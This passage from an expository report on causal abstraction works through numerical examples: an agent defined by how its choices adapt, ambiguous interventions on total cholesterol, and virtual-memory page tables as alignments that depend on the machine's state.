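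In the baker's case, an arrow runs from $\tilde P$, which includes $\sigma^2$, to $\tilde Y$, which includes the slope. Another runs from $\tilde R$ to $\tilde Y$, because the slope also depends on $\tau^2$. The teacher's curve has an arrow from the mechanism for scores to the mechanism for grades. The usual account of altitude and temperature has no arrow between the mechanism nodes.

Kenton and colleagues use these arrows to define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if somebody widened the pipe. A firm that sets the most profitable price is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

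Their simplest example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, which is the decision $D$. The floor is icy, so its position $X$ matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

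$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side. Arrows therefore run to $\tilde D$ from both $\tilde U$ and $\tilde X$.

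Two further experiments show which of these things the mouse wants. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The mouse still responds to the location of the cheese when getting the cheese has no further consequences, but it stops responding if its choices no longer affect where it ends up. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both tests terminal. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and the variable at the other end of the arrow is what the decision is meant to achieve.

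A mechanism can therefore adapt to the distribution of its inputs without being an agent. A camera that recalculates its brightness function from recent pictures would keep doing so even if nobody looked at the results. The baker counts as an agent because she would change how much she bakes if baking affected her profits differently.

The method assumes that agents choose the best available policy and notice the experimenter's changes. It can also miscount agents. For example, when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it identifies one agent instead of two.

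Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle of independent mechanisms fails for agents' decision rules and for the mechanisms those rules adapt to. This may affect even the altitude example. If people founded cities partly for their climate, they would have built at different heights had the relation between height and temperature been different. An arrow would then run from the mechanism for temperature to the mechanism for altitude, but none would run the other way, so a geographer could still take $p(t \mid a)$ from one country to another.

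### Adapting in use and learned earlier

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that made it. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a machine that cools the room. The existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, but the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the replacement. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its design process. They treat a program trained by trial and error the same way. The training process adapts to its environment, but the finished program generally does not, because its rule for choosing actions is fixed.

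The same distinction applies to adaptation to inputs. Suppose a second baker worked out her slope while $\sigma^2$ was 1, wrote it on a card and has followed the card ever since. While $\sigma^2$ stays at 1, she and the first baker respond identically. When it rises to 9, the first baker lowers her slope to 0.1 and the second keeps hers at 0.5. With $\tau^2 = 1$, the average squared error in estimating the relative price is

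$$(1-s)^2\tau^2 + s^2\sigma^2,$$

which comes to 0.90 for the first baker and 2.50 for the second. The second baker makes worse decisions, but an economist who estimated her slope under the old policy can still use it under the new one.

The second baker's card contains information about the old price distribution, just as a fixed camera function reflects the scenes its engineer had in mind. If we date the mechanism nodes, an arrow runs from the price distribution of the earlier years to the second baker's rule, but unlike for the first baker, none runs from today's distribution. A sample from the earlier years cannot distinguish the two bakers, so an economist has to change the distribution and wait long enough for the first baker to notice.

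Engineers can overlook such an arrow when one component of a system has learned from another. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed recommendation system that tries to maximise predicted clicks, calculated from a model of each user's original opinions. This was meant to remove any incentive to change those opinions. If the engineers fitted the predictions to past clicks, however, different reactions to recommendations would have led to different predictions, and so to a different recommendation policy. The system would then have adapted to how its recommendations influence people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

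A fixed rule can also adapt to the distribution if it uses past prices. Suppose the second baker's card tells her to calculate the variance of the general price level over the past ten years and put it into the formula for $s$. The card never changes, but her response to a 2% surprise changes with the variance. Her mechanism is therefore fixed in a model that includes the price history as an input, but depends on the distribution in a model that includes only today's price. The same applies to a trained network whose weights no longer change, since its recent inputs may still affect how it responds to the next one.

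## Total cholesterol: a summary variable whose effect depends on its make-up

The baker's response to prices changes because she learns how prices behave, but a variable's effect can also differ between populations when nothing learns or adapts, if the variable is a sum of parts that do different things. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of total cholesterol. They imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to the researchers, the total has two parts: LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Diets that change the total by the same amount can change the parts in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, real experiments conflicted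 in this way, with a higher total appearing to raise the risk of heart disease in some and lower it in others.

### Two ways to add ten units

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Let $L$ and $H$ be a person's levels of LDL and HDL, $T$ the total, and $R$ a score for the risk of heart disease:

$$T = L + H, \qquad R := 2L - H.$$

The first line has a plain equals sign because the total $T$ is defined by its parts, $L$ and $H$, rather than caused by them. Nobody can change $T$ without changing $L$ or $H$.

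Suppose a diet raises the total by 10. If the rise consists of 8 units of LDL and 2 of HDL, the risk score goes up by 16 − 2 = 14. If it consists of 2 units of LDL and 8 of HDL, the score changes by 4 − 8 = −4. In general, if a share $s$ of the rise is LDL, the score changes by

$$10\,\big(2s - (1-s)\big) = 10\,(3s-1),$$

which is zero when a third of the rise is LDL. So there is no single answer to the question of what raising total cholesterol by 10 does to the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention like this ambiguous, because the value of the total does not determine the values of the underlying causes. The ambiguity doesn't require HDL to be protective. If HDL had no effect at all, the same two diets would raise the score by 16 and by 4.

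In their own probabilistic version, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 0.8 if the high one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL. In the population as a whole, the probability is about 0.48, so setting everyone's total to medium could make heart disease much more common or much rarer, depending on which kind is high.

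A researcher who knows about the two kinds of cholesterol could report both numbers, or average them using a guess about how likely each kind of change is. A researcher who doesn't know about them could at least answer "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines object only to reporting one of the numbers as the effect of total cholesterol. A randomised trial would lead researchers to do this, because it tests a particular diet or drug, and its data would not show that another treatment with the same effect on total cholesterol might affect the heart differently.

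### Stable parts and an unstable total

The same problem arises when researchers only observe people and don't intervene. Suppose LDL and HDL vary independently in a population, each with a normal distribution, and let $\sigma_L^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$ be their variances. The average difference in risk score between people whose totals differ by one unit is the covariance of $R$ and $T$ divided by the variance of $T$:

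$$\frac{2\sigma_L^2 - \sigma_H^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_H^2}.$$

The table compares two invented populations with the same average levels of LDL and HDL.

| | Mostly LDL varies | Mostly HDL varies |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of LDL | 4 | 1 |
| Variance of HDL | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of the total | 5 | 5 |
| Difference in risk score per unit of total | +1.4 | −0.4 |

Where most of the variation in total cholesterol comes from LDL, people whose total is 10 units above average have, on average, 8 more units of LDL and 2 more of HDL, so their risk score is 14 above average. Where most of the variation comes from HDL, people whose total is 10 units above average have a risk score that is, on average, 4 below average.

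Cholesterol affects the heart in the same way in both populations, since $R := 2L - H$ holds in each. The alignment between the levels is also the same, because the total is always LDL plus HDL. But the high-level mechanism $p(r \mid t)$ differs, so it depends on the distribution of the low-level variables. A researcher who records only totals and risk scores would find that the total has opposite effects on risk in the two populations, even though its distribution is exactly the same in both.

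Other low-level changes do alter the distribution of the total. If the variance of LDL falls from 4 to 1 while that of HDL stays at 1, the variance of the total falls from 5 to 2 and the slope from 1.4 to 0.5. Changing only $p(l)$ at the low level has therefore changed both $p(t)$ and $p(r \mid t)$ at the high level. A researcher without the low-level model could easily conclude that the system violates the principle of independent mechanisms.

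The slope formula is closely related to the baker's, but its coefficients are 2 for LDL and −1 for HDL, while hers are 0 for the general price level and 1 for the relative price. Her slope also describes a decision, which she makes without seeing the two prices separately. Her response therefore still changes with their variances even if an economist adds both prices to the model. In the cholesterol model, no mechanism depends on the distribution once LDL and HDL are included as separate variables.

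### When a sum is a safe summary

A summary variable is sound if every low-level intervention that sets it to a given value has the same effect on the other high-level variables. The test for causal abstraction implies this condition, because all these interventions translate to the same high-level intervention, which can have only one result.

Rubenstein and colleagues show that a linear model of averages is guaranteed to match the low-level model if every low-level cause has the same total effect. A cause's total effect is the sum of its effects on all the low-level variables it influences. The cholesterol example has only one effect variable, so the totals are the coefficients, 2 and −1, and the condition fails. If both coefficients were 2, $R$ would equal $2T$. Ten more units of total cholesterol would raise the score by 20 whatever their make-up, and the slope would be 2 in every population.

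Beckers and Halpern likewise warn against replacing variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. The original test of Rubenstein and colleagues can miss this problem. Suppose everyone in a population has four times as much LDL as HDL, and the only interventions considered are diets that keep this ratio. Then $R = 1.4\,T$ always holds, and the model with only the total passes the original test. It fails Beckers and Halpern's stricter test, which requires a match for every distribution, because people in another population may have different ratios.

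Changing the weights in a summary variable can sometimes make its effect unambiguous. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Aggregation* that a weighted sum has an unambiguous effect as long as the effects of its parts are proportional to their weights. A doctor could therefore replace total cholesterol with the score $2L - H$, which would have an unambiguous effect on the heart.

But a summary that works for one effect may fail for another. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whenever the total is medium, whether HDL or LDL is the high one. HDL also affects another disease, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease but an ambiguous one on the other disease, because HDL could be either high or low.

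Two parts of a total will seldom have exactly equal effects by chance, but sometimes their effects are equal because they act through the total. For example, the load on a lift's cable depends on the passengers' total weight, so it doesn't matter which of them is heavy. Many methods for learning causal graphs assume faithfulness, which means that variables are never independent merely because numbers happen to match. Spirtes and Scheines point out that faithfulness would exclude every case in which a total has a definite effect, so they relax the assumption for these cases.

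### Paradoxical confounding

A relation between two variables is confounded if observing a value of the cause leads to a different prediction of the effect than setting the cause to that value, usually because the two variables share a common cause. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that for summary variables, whether a relation is confounded can depend on how one intervenes.

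They describe two identical shops that each sell two products. Suppose the prices are €5 and €1, and that sales of the two products vary independently and by the same amount. In both shops' records, each extra item sold goes with €3 more revenue on average. Both owners want to know what would happen if they set total sales to a chosen number.

The owner of shop A sets the total number of items sold by picking a mix of products at random from those that usually accompany that total. Her revenue rises by €3 per extra item, as in the records, so she concludes that the relation is unconfounded. The owner of shop B waits to see how many €5 items he sells, then advertises the €1 product until the total reaches his target. His revenue rises by only €1 per extra item, so he concludes that the records are confounded by sales of the €5 product, which increase both the total and the revenue. Each owner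 is right about their own intervention, and the low-level model contains no common cause of sales and revenue.

The reverse can also happen. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, customers who buy an item on promotion also buy one at full price. Promotions are then a real common cause of full-price sales and revenue. Suppose the full prices are €10 and €2, each promotional item brings in €1, and sales of both products again vary independently and by the same amount. In the records, an extra full-price sale goes with an average of (11 + 3)/2 = €7, including the promotional item. An owner who adds full-price sales without promotions, half of them of each product, earns only €6 per sale. But if five in every eight of the added sales are of the €10 product, she earns

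$$10 \times \tfrac{5}{8} + 2 \times \tfrac{3}{8} = 7$$

euros per sale, the same as in the records. With the right amount of random variation in the mix, the spread of revenue matches too, and the relation appears unconfounded. No mix could achieve this if both products had the same full price.

So agreement between an experiment and observational data is weaker evidence against a common cause when the variable is a sum. In this example, the promotions still affect both sales and revenue, but the more expensive mix makes up for the missing promotional income.

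### What natural experiments measure

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they often look for an instrument, something that changes the cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. In 1991, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of education on wages. As with Cartwright's pill, the estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the cause.

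Tsao and colleagues show that if the cause is a sum, this estimate applies only to the mix of components that the instrument changes. Suppose one genetic variant raises LDL by 3 and HDL by 1. It raises the total by 4 and the risk score by 5, so the estimate is 1.25 per unit. Another variant raises LDL by 1 and HDL by 3. It also raises the total by 4 but lowers the risk score by 1, so the estimate is −0.25. The estimates have opposite signs even though both variants affect the heart only through cholesterol.

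More data would not help. In one of their simulations, the two parts of a sum have effects of 1 and 2, and the instrument changes both equally. The formula gives 1.5, and larger samples only bring the estimate closer to that number. The true effect of raising the sum by one unit ranges from 0 to 4, depending on how an intervention divides the unit between the parts. (It can lie outside the range from 1 to 2 because an intervention can raise one part by more than a unit while lowering the other.)

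The estimate is correct for every intervention only if the parts have effects in proportion to their weights. For education, this would mean that an extra month of kindergarten raises later wages by as much as an extra month of high school. Otherwise, the intervention has to change the parts in a suitable mix, such as the instrument's own. Tsao and colleagues call this requirement "highly contrived". That is fair for most education policies, which have little in common with a birth date, but it seems too pessimistic for a drug that imitates a genetic variant, since the drug may well change LDL and HDL in similar proportions to the variant.

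### Keeping track of the lost information

Researchers often have to use summaries that fail the condition, because the details are too numerous or nobody recorded them. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls such summaries lossy and shows how to reason with them.

In their main example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. Customers with the good cheap plan have their claims approved with probability 0.9, and those with the bad one with probability 0.1. Among its cheap plans, the first company sells the good one four times as often as the bad one, while the second company does the opposite. A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. What happens if someone gives a customer a cheap plan? If the mix follows each company's usual sales, the probability of approval at the first company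 is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$

and at the second it is 0.26.

In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the high-level model, the company still makes a difference once we know that the plan is cheap, because it is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has. The high-level graph therefore needs an arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the resulting graph contains every necessary arrow and no others. By the same reasoning, a graph that replaces LDL and HDL with total cholesterol needs an arrow from diet to heart disease, even if diet affects the heart only through LDL and HDL.

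Their method treats the lost detail as a noise term. A hard intervention on the summary then corresponds to a soft intervention at the low level, which picks among the possible details at random, with probabilities set by how often each occurs given the variable's causes. They also consider giving each customer whichever plan he would have bought anyway. This doesn't specify what to do with someone who would have bought the expensive plan, and it introduces new confounding, because the reasons for the original choice would now affect the outcome too.

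Xia and Bareinboim tested the additional arrow on coloured images of handwritten digits. They reduced each image to whether its colour was light or dark, and trained neural networks to estimate how setting the shade would change the image's colour label for a given digit. The network that used the ordinary graph did not learn the right answer even with more data. With the added arrow, the network's error fell as the sample grew, and was smaller than the error of a network that used the full images.

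### Split the variable, state the intervention or fix the mix

The most complete remedy is to split total cholesterol into separate variables for LDL and HDL, which makes every mechanism in the example stable again. A doctor can then predict the effect of any diet once she knows how it changes each kind. But this requires measuring both kinds, and LDL might itself turn out to be a mixture of particles with different effects, in which case the same problem would return. Splitting also gives up the simplicity of a single summary variable. Zhu and colleagues describe a retailer that sells thousands of products and whose managers want to reason about total sales. A model with a variable for each product would be of little use to them.

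Another option is to keep the total but state how the intervention changes it. "Eating this diet for a year" has a clearer effect than "raising total cholesterol by 10", and a trial can measure that effect even if the researchers don't know about LDL. The result applies only to that diet, and only to people in whom it changes the two kinds of cholesterol in similar proportions. Tsao and colleagues argue that every causal claim about a sum already assumes some such description, though researchers usually leave it out. Sometimes the description gives a simple high-level rule. For example, if a company enters a new country where customers have the same tastes, sales of every product rise by the same percentage, so the average price stays the same and revenue rises in proportion to total sales.

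A researcher can also assume a mix, usually the one already found among people with a given total. The owner of shop A did this, and Zhu and colleagues call it the natural way to carry out the intervention. They prove that, under this intervention, the high-level relation is unconfounded if the low-level relation is. This is the easiest of the three remedies because the researcher can read the effect directly from existing records without knowing the low-level equations.

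The effect under the natural mix is also the least portable. Its slope is 1.4 in one of the invented populations and −0.4 in the other, so anyone who applies the result to a new population has to check that the mix is similar there. Such an intervention may also be hard to carry out. The retailer would have to draw a sales figure for every product at random from the right joint distribution and then meet all those targets. Tsao and colleagues add that the records contain no mix for totals that nobody has yet had. They also warn against simply waiting for people with the right total to appear, because any common cause of cholesterol and heart disease would then look like an effect of cholesterol.

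In some systems, such as Zhu and colleagues' example of a gas in equilibrium, physics fixes the mix of underlying states. Whether an engineer measures the pressure or sets it, the molecules are equally likely to be in any of the states that fit the large-scale measurements. She can therefore treat pressure as a cause without specifying how she arranged the molecules. Nothing fixes the mix in the cholesterol example, since a diet that mainly raises LDL changes it.

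## Virtual memory: an alignment that moves while the causal model holds

Total cholesterol is always LDL plus HDL, but its effect on the heart differs between populations. Virtual memory shows the reverse pattern. The physical location of a program's data changes with the computer's workload, but the causal relations the programmer relies on stay the same.

A computer with virtual memory divides a program's addresses into blocks called pages, and the physical memory into frames of the same size. A page table lists the frame that holds each page. *Virtual Addressing and Paging* (Lechtenbörger, 2024) gives an example with blocks of 1,024 words, in which pages 0, 1 and 2 of a program are in frames 4, 5 and 12. Suppose the program changes the variable at address 2,049. Since 2,049 = 2 × 1,024 + 1, this is position 1 of page 2. The hardware finds frame 12 in the table and changes physical address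 12 × 1,024 + 1 = 12,289, which does not appear in the program.

The operating system fills in the table while the program runs. If a program uses a page that is not in memory, the hardware interrupts it with a page fault, and the operating system finds a frame for the page. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Virtual Memory* (2017), the frame a page gets depends on which frames are free at that moment, so after a while the pages are in no particular order. If no frame is free, the operating system moves another page to disk, often the one unused for longest.

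The location of page 1 therefore depends on what this program and all the others have been doing. But if the program writes a number to page 1, it will still read that number from page 1 later.

### Three pages and three frames

Take a computer with three frames that each hold one number, and a program with three pages. Let $p(v)$ be the frame that the table lists for page $v$, and let $m(f)$ be the number in frame $f$. A program that reads page $v$ gets

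$$w(v) = m(p(v)).$$

Suppose the page table maps pages 0, 1 and 2 to frames 2, 0 and 1, and frames 0, 1 and 2 hold 10, 20 and 30. Page 0 is in frame 2, so the program reads 30 from it. It reads 10 from page 1 and 20 from page 2. The table below shows what several actions do. All but the last start from this state.

| Action | Page table $p$ | Frames $m$ | What the program reads, $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
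| None | 2, 0, 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 30, 10, 20 |
| Write 99 to page 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 99, 20, 30 | 30, 99, 20 |
| Swap the table entries of pages 0 and 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 30, 20 |
| Swap the entries and the contents of the two frames | 0, 2, 1 | 30, 20, 10 | 30, 10, 20 |
| After that, write 99 to page 1 | 0, 2, 1 | 30, 20, 99 | 30, 99, 20 |

Swapping only the two entries changes what the program reads from both pages. If the operating system also swaps the contents of the two frames, the program reads the same numbers as before. Writing 99 to page 1 now changes frame 2 instead of frame 0, but the effect on the program is the same.

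The programmer's causal model contains neither frames nor a table. At each step $t$ it has one variable for every page, with the mechanism

$$w_{t+1}(v) := \begin{cases} x & \text{if the program writes } x \text{ to page } v \text{ at step } t,\\ w_t(v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To check that this high-level model matches the computer, let the alignment be $w(v) = m(p(v))$. Writing $x$ to page $v$ puts $x$ in frame $p(v)$. Afterwards, a read of page $u$ returns $x$ if $p(u) = p(v)$, and the old value of page $u$ otherwise. If no two pages share a frame, $p(u) = p(v)$ only when $u = v$, so the write changes only page $v$. When the operating system moves a page together with its contents, no page's value changes.

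This argument holds for every possible table, so it holds for every distribution of workloads, as Beckers and Halpern's stricter test requires.

### Page 1 has no frame of its own

A match of this kind does not specify where each high-level variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about exact transformations in general and explains that constructive abstraction supplies that information.

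In a constructive abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues define it, the alignment sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and sometimes one more for variables that the high-level model ignores. Each high-level variable has its own map, which turns the values in its group into a value of that variable. The high-level model must also pass the usual test for causal abstraction. The circuit and the small neural network from the beginning of the report meet this definition, because each of the two middle gates has its own pair of units.

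The pages of a program do not have separate groups of this kind. A read of page 1 must return the value of the high-level variable $W_1$. When the table is 2, 0, 1, changing frame 0 changes what the program reads from page 1, so frame 0 must belong to the group for $W_1$. When the table is 0, 2, 1, changing frame 0 changes what the program reads from page 0, so it must also belong to the group for $W_0$. Two possible tables are therefore enough to make the groups overlap, which the definition forbids.

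Putting the table and all three frames into a single group would avoid the overlap. The program's whole memory would then be one high-level variable, with values such as (30, 10, 20). This satisfies the definition, but the model would no longer provide what the programmer wanted, a way to change page 1 without changing pages 0 and 2.

The interventions also fail to correspond. The definition of causal abstraction assigns each low-level intervention a single high-level one. But setting frame 0 to 99 intervenes on page 1 under one table and on page 0 under the other, so we can't identify the high-level intervention without knowing the table.

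### Describing the computer in terms of pages

The solution is to describe the low-level system with different variables before grouping them. Geiger and colleagues call this a bijective translation, because the map between the old and new variables is one-to-one and loses no information. In one of their examples, a model treats two numbers as the coordinates of a point, rotates them by 20 degrees, and stores the results. Neither stored number equals either of the originals, so no grouping of the stored numbers will separate the originals. Rotating the stored coordinates back recovers both.

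For virtual memory, the translation replaces the frames with the pages:

$$(p, m) \longmapsto (p, w), \qquad w(v) = m(p(v)).$$

If every frame holds exactly one page, $p$ is a permutation and has an inverse $p^{-1}$, which gives the page that each frame holds. The original description is then recoverable from the new one:

$$m(f) = w(p^{-1}(f)).$$

For example, suppose the table is 2, 0, 1 and pages 0, 1 and 2 contain 30, 10 and 20. Then frame 0 contains 10 (from page 1), frame 1 contains 20 (from page 2), and frame 2 contains 30 (from page 0). The table must be treated as a single variable with six possible values. If each entry were a separate variable, one could set two entries to the same frame, and the map would no longer have an inverse.

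In the new description, each page has its own variable and the mechanism for $w$ does not contain $p$, so we can put $p$ in the group that the high-level model ignores. The programmer's model is a constructive abstraction of the translated computer, but not of the original one. Geiger and colleagues call this combination "abstraction-under-translation" and propose it as a definition of what it means for a physical system to implement a computation.

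Real computers have far more frames than one program needs. The contents of a frame that holds none of the program's pages would be missing from $w$, so the translation would lose them. One can avoid this by numbering the leftover frames as extra pages that the program never uses, and ignoring those pages too.

The choice of variables also affects which actions look simple. If the variables are the table and the frames, moving a page requires two matching changes, one to the table and one to the contents. Someone who saw only the first change could predict the second, so the operating system's actions look like the coordinated changes to settlement and atmospheric physics in the altitude example. If the variables are the table and the pages, a move changes only $p$, and a write changes only one page. If we start from the elementary actions, as Janzing and Garrido Mejia do, and those actions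 are moves and writes, the pages are the better causal variables. The frames are better for an engineer who edits table entries by hand without moving the contents.

### Interventions that combine like writes

Writing 99 to page 1 means looking up page 1 in the table and putting 99 in whichever frame is listed there, so it is not a hard intervention on any particular frame. Geiger and colleagues allow for such instructions by defining an intervention broadly, as any rule for turning a model's old mechanisms into new ones. This definition would allow almost anything, so they single out sets of interventions that combine in the same way as hard interventions do, and call such a set an intervention algebra.

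Hard interventions follow two rules. If two of them set different variables, their order makes no difference. If two of them set the same variable, the result is the same as applying only the later one. Flipping a bit breaks the second rule, because two flips restore the original value and one flip does not.

Page writes satisfy both rules. If the program writes 5 to page 0 and 99 to page 1, the numbers go to different frames, so the order doesn't matter. If it writes 99 to page 1 and then 7, page 1 holds 7. This is expected because a program's assignments to its variables also form an intervention algebra. Geiger and colleagues show that every intervention algebra has the same structure as some set of assignments.

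We can add moves to the set without breaking the rules. A move changes the table to a given arrangement and moves each page's contents to its new frame. If we write 99 to page 1 and then move to the table 0, 2, 1, the program reads 30, 99, 20. Moving first and then writing gives the same result, with the same numbers in the same frames.

Changing the table without moving the contents does break them. Starting from the original state, suppose someone sets the table to 0, 2, 1 and leaves the frames alone. If the program then writes 99 to page 1, it reads 10, 99, 20. If the program writes before the table changes, it reads 99, 30, 20. Such table changes therefore cannot belong to the same intervention algebra as page writes, but they do form one with direct writes to frames, since $p$ and the frames are separate variables in the original description.

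An intervention algebra thus guarantees that one can set one high-level variable and leave the rest as they were, and that earlier interventions on that variable do not matter. Geiger and colleagues note that interventions obtained from a translation always have this property. The property does not show whether the interventions are natural for the system, and unrestricted translations make the definition of implementation far too easy to satisfy.

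A second circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how unnatural a translation between circuits can be. The original circuit compares each pair of inputs and then compares the two results. The second circuit has one gate, $D_1$, that compares the first pair, and another, $D_2$, that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part of it compares the second pair alone. A one-to-one translation still turns it into the original, because $D_1$ and $D_2$ together determine whether the second pair matches. Holding the result for the first pair at "match" requires fixing $D_1$ at 1 and rebuilding $D_2$ so that it depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that the second circuit does not really carry out the original algorithm.

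Virtual memory is a much better case for translation. The hardware looks up $p(v)$ every time the program uses a page, so the computer itself translates as the alignment requires, and nobody has to rebuild anything to write to page 1.

### The rule "page 1 is frame 0"

An engineer who had never heard of page tables could look for page 1 by writing 99 to a frame and checking whether the program then reads 99 from page 1. Suppose frame 0 on a quiet computer is usually free when the program first needs page 1, so the page ends up there in 95% of runs. She concludes that page 1 is frame 0. On a busy computer, another program is usually using that frame, so her rule is correct in only 20% of runs. In the other 80%, writing to frame 0 overwrites something else.

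The probability that writing to frame 0 affects what the program reads from page 1 has fallen from 0.95 to 0.20, much as the baker's response to prices fell when inflation became erratic. The mechanism for reading memory is the same on both computers, although the drop makes it look as though it has changed. The engineer can check this by recording the table in every run. On both computers, her write always works when the table sends page 1 to frame 0 and never works otherwise. The two workloads differ only in how often the table does that. If the busy computer had a different mechanism for reading memory, some difference between the computers would remain after she had sorted the runs by table.

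"Page 1 is frame 0" is a distribution-dependent alignment, since it is right for some workloads and wrong for others. "Page 1 is the frame that the table lists for it" is a state-dependent alignment, a fixed rule that picks out a frame according to the table, which is another part of the computer's state. The engineer can use this rule on both computers without knowing their workloads. This is possible because the frames, unlike the two kinds of cholesterol, are interchangeable for the purpose of running the program.

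The page table is a real part of the machine, and others can check the claim that it matters. They can find it in memory, read its entries and predict the result of the next write. They can also change an entry and see whether the program's data change as the alignment implies. These checks address the worry that adding variables until the rule becomes stable is too easy, which also arose when the aiming of a particle beam became part of the mechanism.

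The workload does influence the table. An operating system that always removes the least recently used page follows a fixed rule, but the rule's input is the recent history of page use, so a different pattern of use leads to a different distribution of tables. This is like the baker whose card tells her to recalculate the variance of prices every year, except that her customers notice when her response changes, whereas the programmer's model does not contain the table.

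### How complicated may the map be?

Joslin argued in 2006 that features such as virtual memory cause serious problems for any theory on which a physical system implements a computer if its parts map onto the parts of an abstract machine. Joslin's objection is that these features make the map too complex, especially for theories that accept only simple maps. Millhouse (2018) replies in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* that Joslin overstates the complexity, and that such cases may even be a reason to prefer a test based on simplicity.

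The three-page example supports Millhouse on this point. Listing the location of every page for each possible table would take six lists for three pages, and about 21 trillion for sixteen pages in sixteen frames. But the rule "find the frame in the table, then read the frame" is equally short in both cases. A list of locations for one workload is also short, but it is wrong as soon as the table changes.

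A further philosophical worry is that the frames and the table already determine everything the computer does, leaving nothing for pages to cause. Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, argues that virtual machines (machines that exist in software) can have causal powers even though the physical machine beneath them has no causal gaps. If causes are things that are useful for manipulating their effects, page 1 plausibly counts as a cause. Writing to page 1 changes what the program later reads from it under every table, while writing to frame 0 does so only under some. Someone who wants to change the program's data without knowing the table should therefore act on the page, even though the page is not an extra physical thing alongside the frames.

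### Abstraction functions in program verification

Computer scientists who prove programs correct have long used state-dependent alignments. They start with a specification, often a simpler program that shows how the real program should behave. An abstraction function maps each state of the real program to a state of the specification. If every step of the real program corresponds to a permitted step of the specification, or to no step at all, the program will never do anything visible that the specification forbids. The rule $w(v) = m(p(v))$ is an abstraction function for virtual memory. A page write corresponds to a write in the specification, and a move corresponds to no step.

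The MIT course handout *Generalizing Abstraction Functions* (2006) describes another state-dependent case, in which a system keeps several copies of one stored value, each with a sequence number. The true value is always the one with the highest number, but the copies that hold it can change. Suppose three copies hold 7, 9 and 9, with sequence numbers 4, 5 and 5. The stored value is 9. If the next write puts 12 in the first two copies with sequence number 6, the stored value becomes 12 and the third copy is out of date.

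Moving a page takes several steps in practice, and the abstraction function has to give the right result between them. Suppose frame 3 is spare. The operating system copies the 10 from frame 0 to frame 3, then changes the table entry for page 1 from 0 to 3. The program would read 10 from page 1 before, between and after these steps. But if it writes 99 to page 1 between them, the 99 goes to frame 0, and the program reads 10 again once the table has changed. To prevent this, the operating system can mark the page as unavailable before copying it, so that an attempted write causes a fault and the program has to wait. The MIT handout treats a similar problem, where code writes a large block of memory one piece at a time. The abstraction function counts the whole block as written when the first piece changes, and the code makes readers wait until the last piece is written.

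Sometimes no abstraction function exists, because the specification contains more information than the code. In another example from the handout, the specification of a statistical database stores a collection of numbers and reports its size, mean and variance. The code stores only the count, the sum and the sum of the squares. It stores the same values for the collections 1, 5, 6 and 2, 3, 7, which both have a count of 3, a sum of 12 and a sum of squares of 62. The proof therefore adds a history variable, which records the full collection but does not affect what the code does.

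An engineer who records only the frames of the three-page computer faces the same difficulty. If the frames hold 10, 20 and 30, the program could have any of six different memories, one for each page table. She too needs another variable, in this case the page table. Changing it alters the program's data, while changing a history variable would have no effect on anything the program does.

The handout also describes specifications that make a choice earlier than the code does. One of them internally picks 2 or 3, outputs 1, and then outputs the number it picked. The code outputs 1 first and picks afterwards. The two have the same visible behaviour, but after the first output the code's state doesn't yet determine which number the specification has picked. A proof can supply that number by adding a prophecy variable, which records in advance what the code will choose. Martín Abadi and Leslie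 Lamport, who introduced prophecy variables, proved in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991) that, under fairly general conditions, adding history and prophecy variables to correct code can always yield a suitable map.

That result is of limited help for causal claims, because a proof of correctness covers only the steps that the code can take, while a causal abstraction must also give the right answers about interventions. Changing a prophecy variable would mean changing a choice that the code has not made yet, and there may be nothing in the machine's current state that corresponds to that choice. The alignment for virtual memory avoids this problem because it uses only the current table and contents.

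### Shared pages and pages on disk

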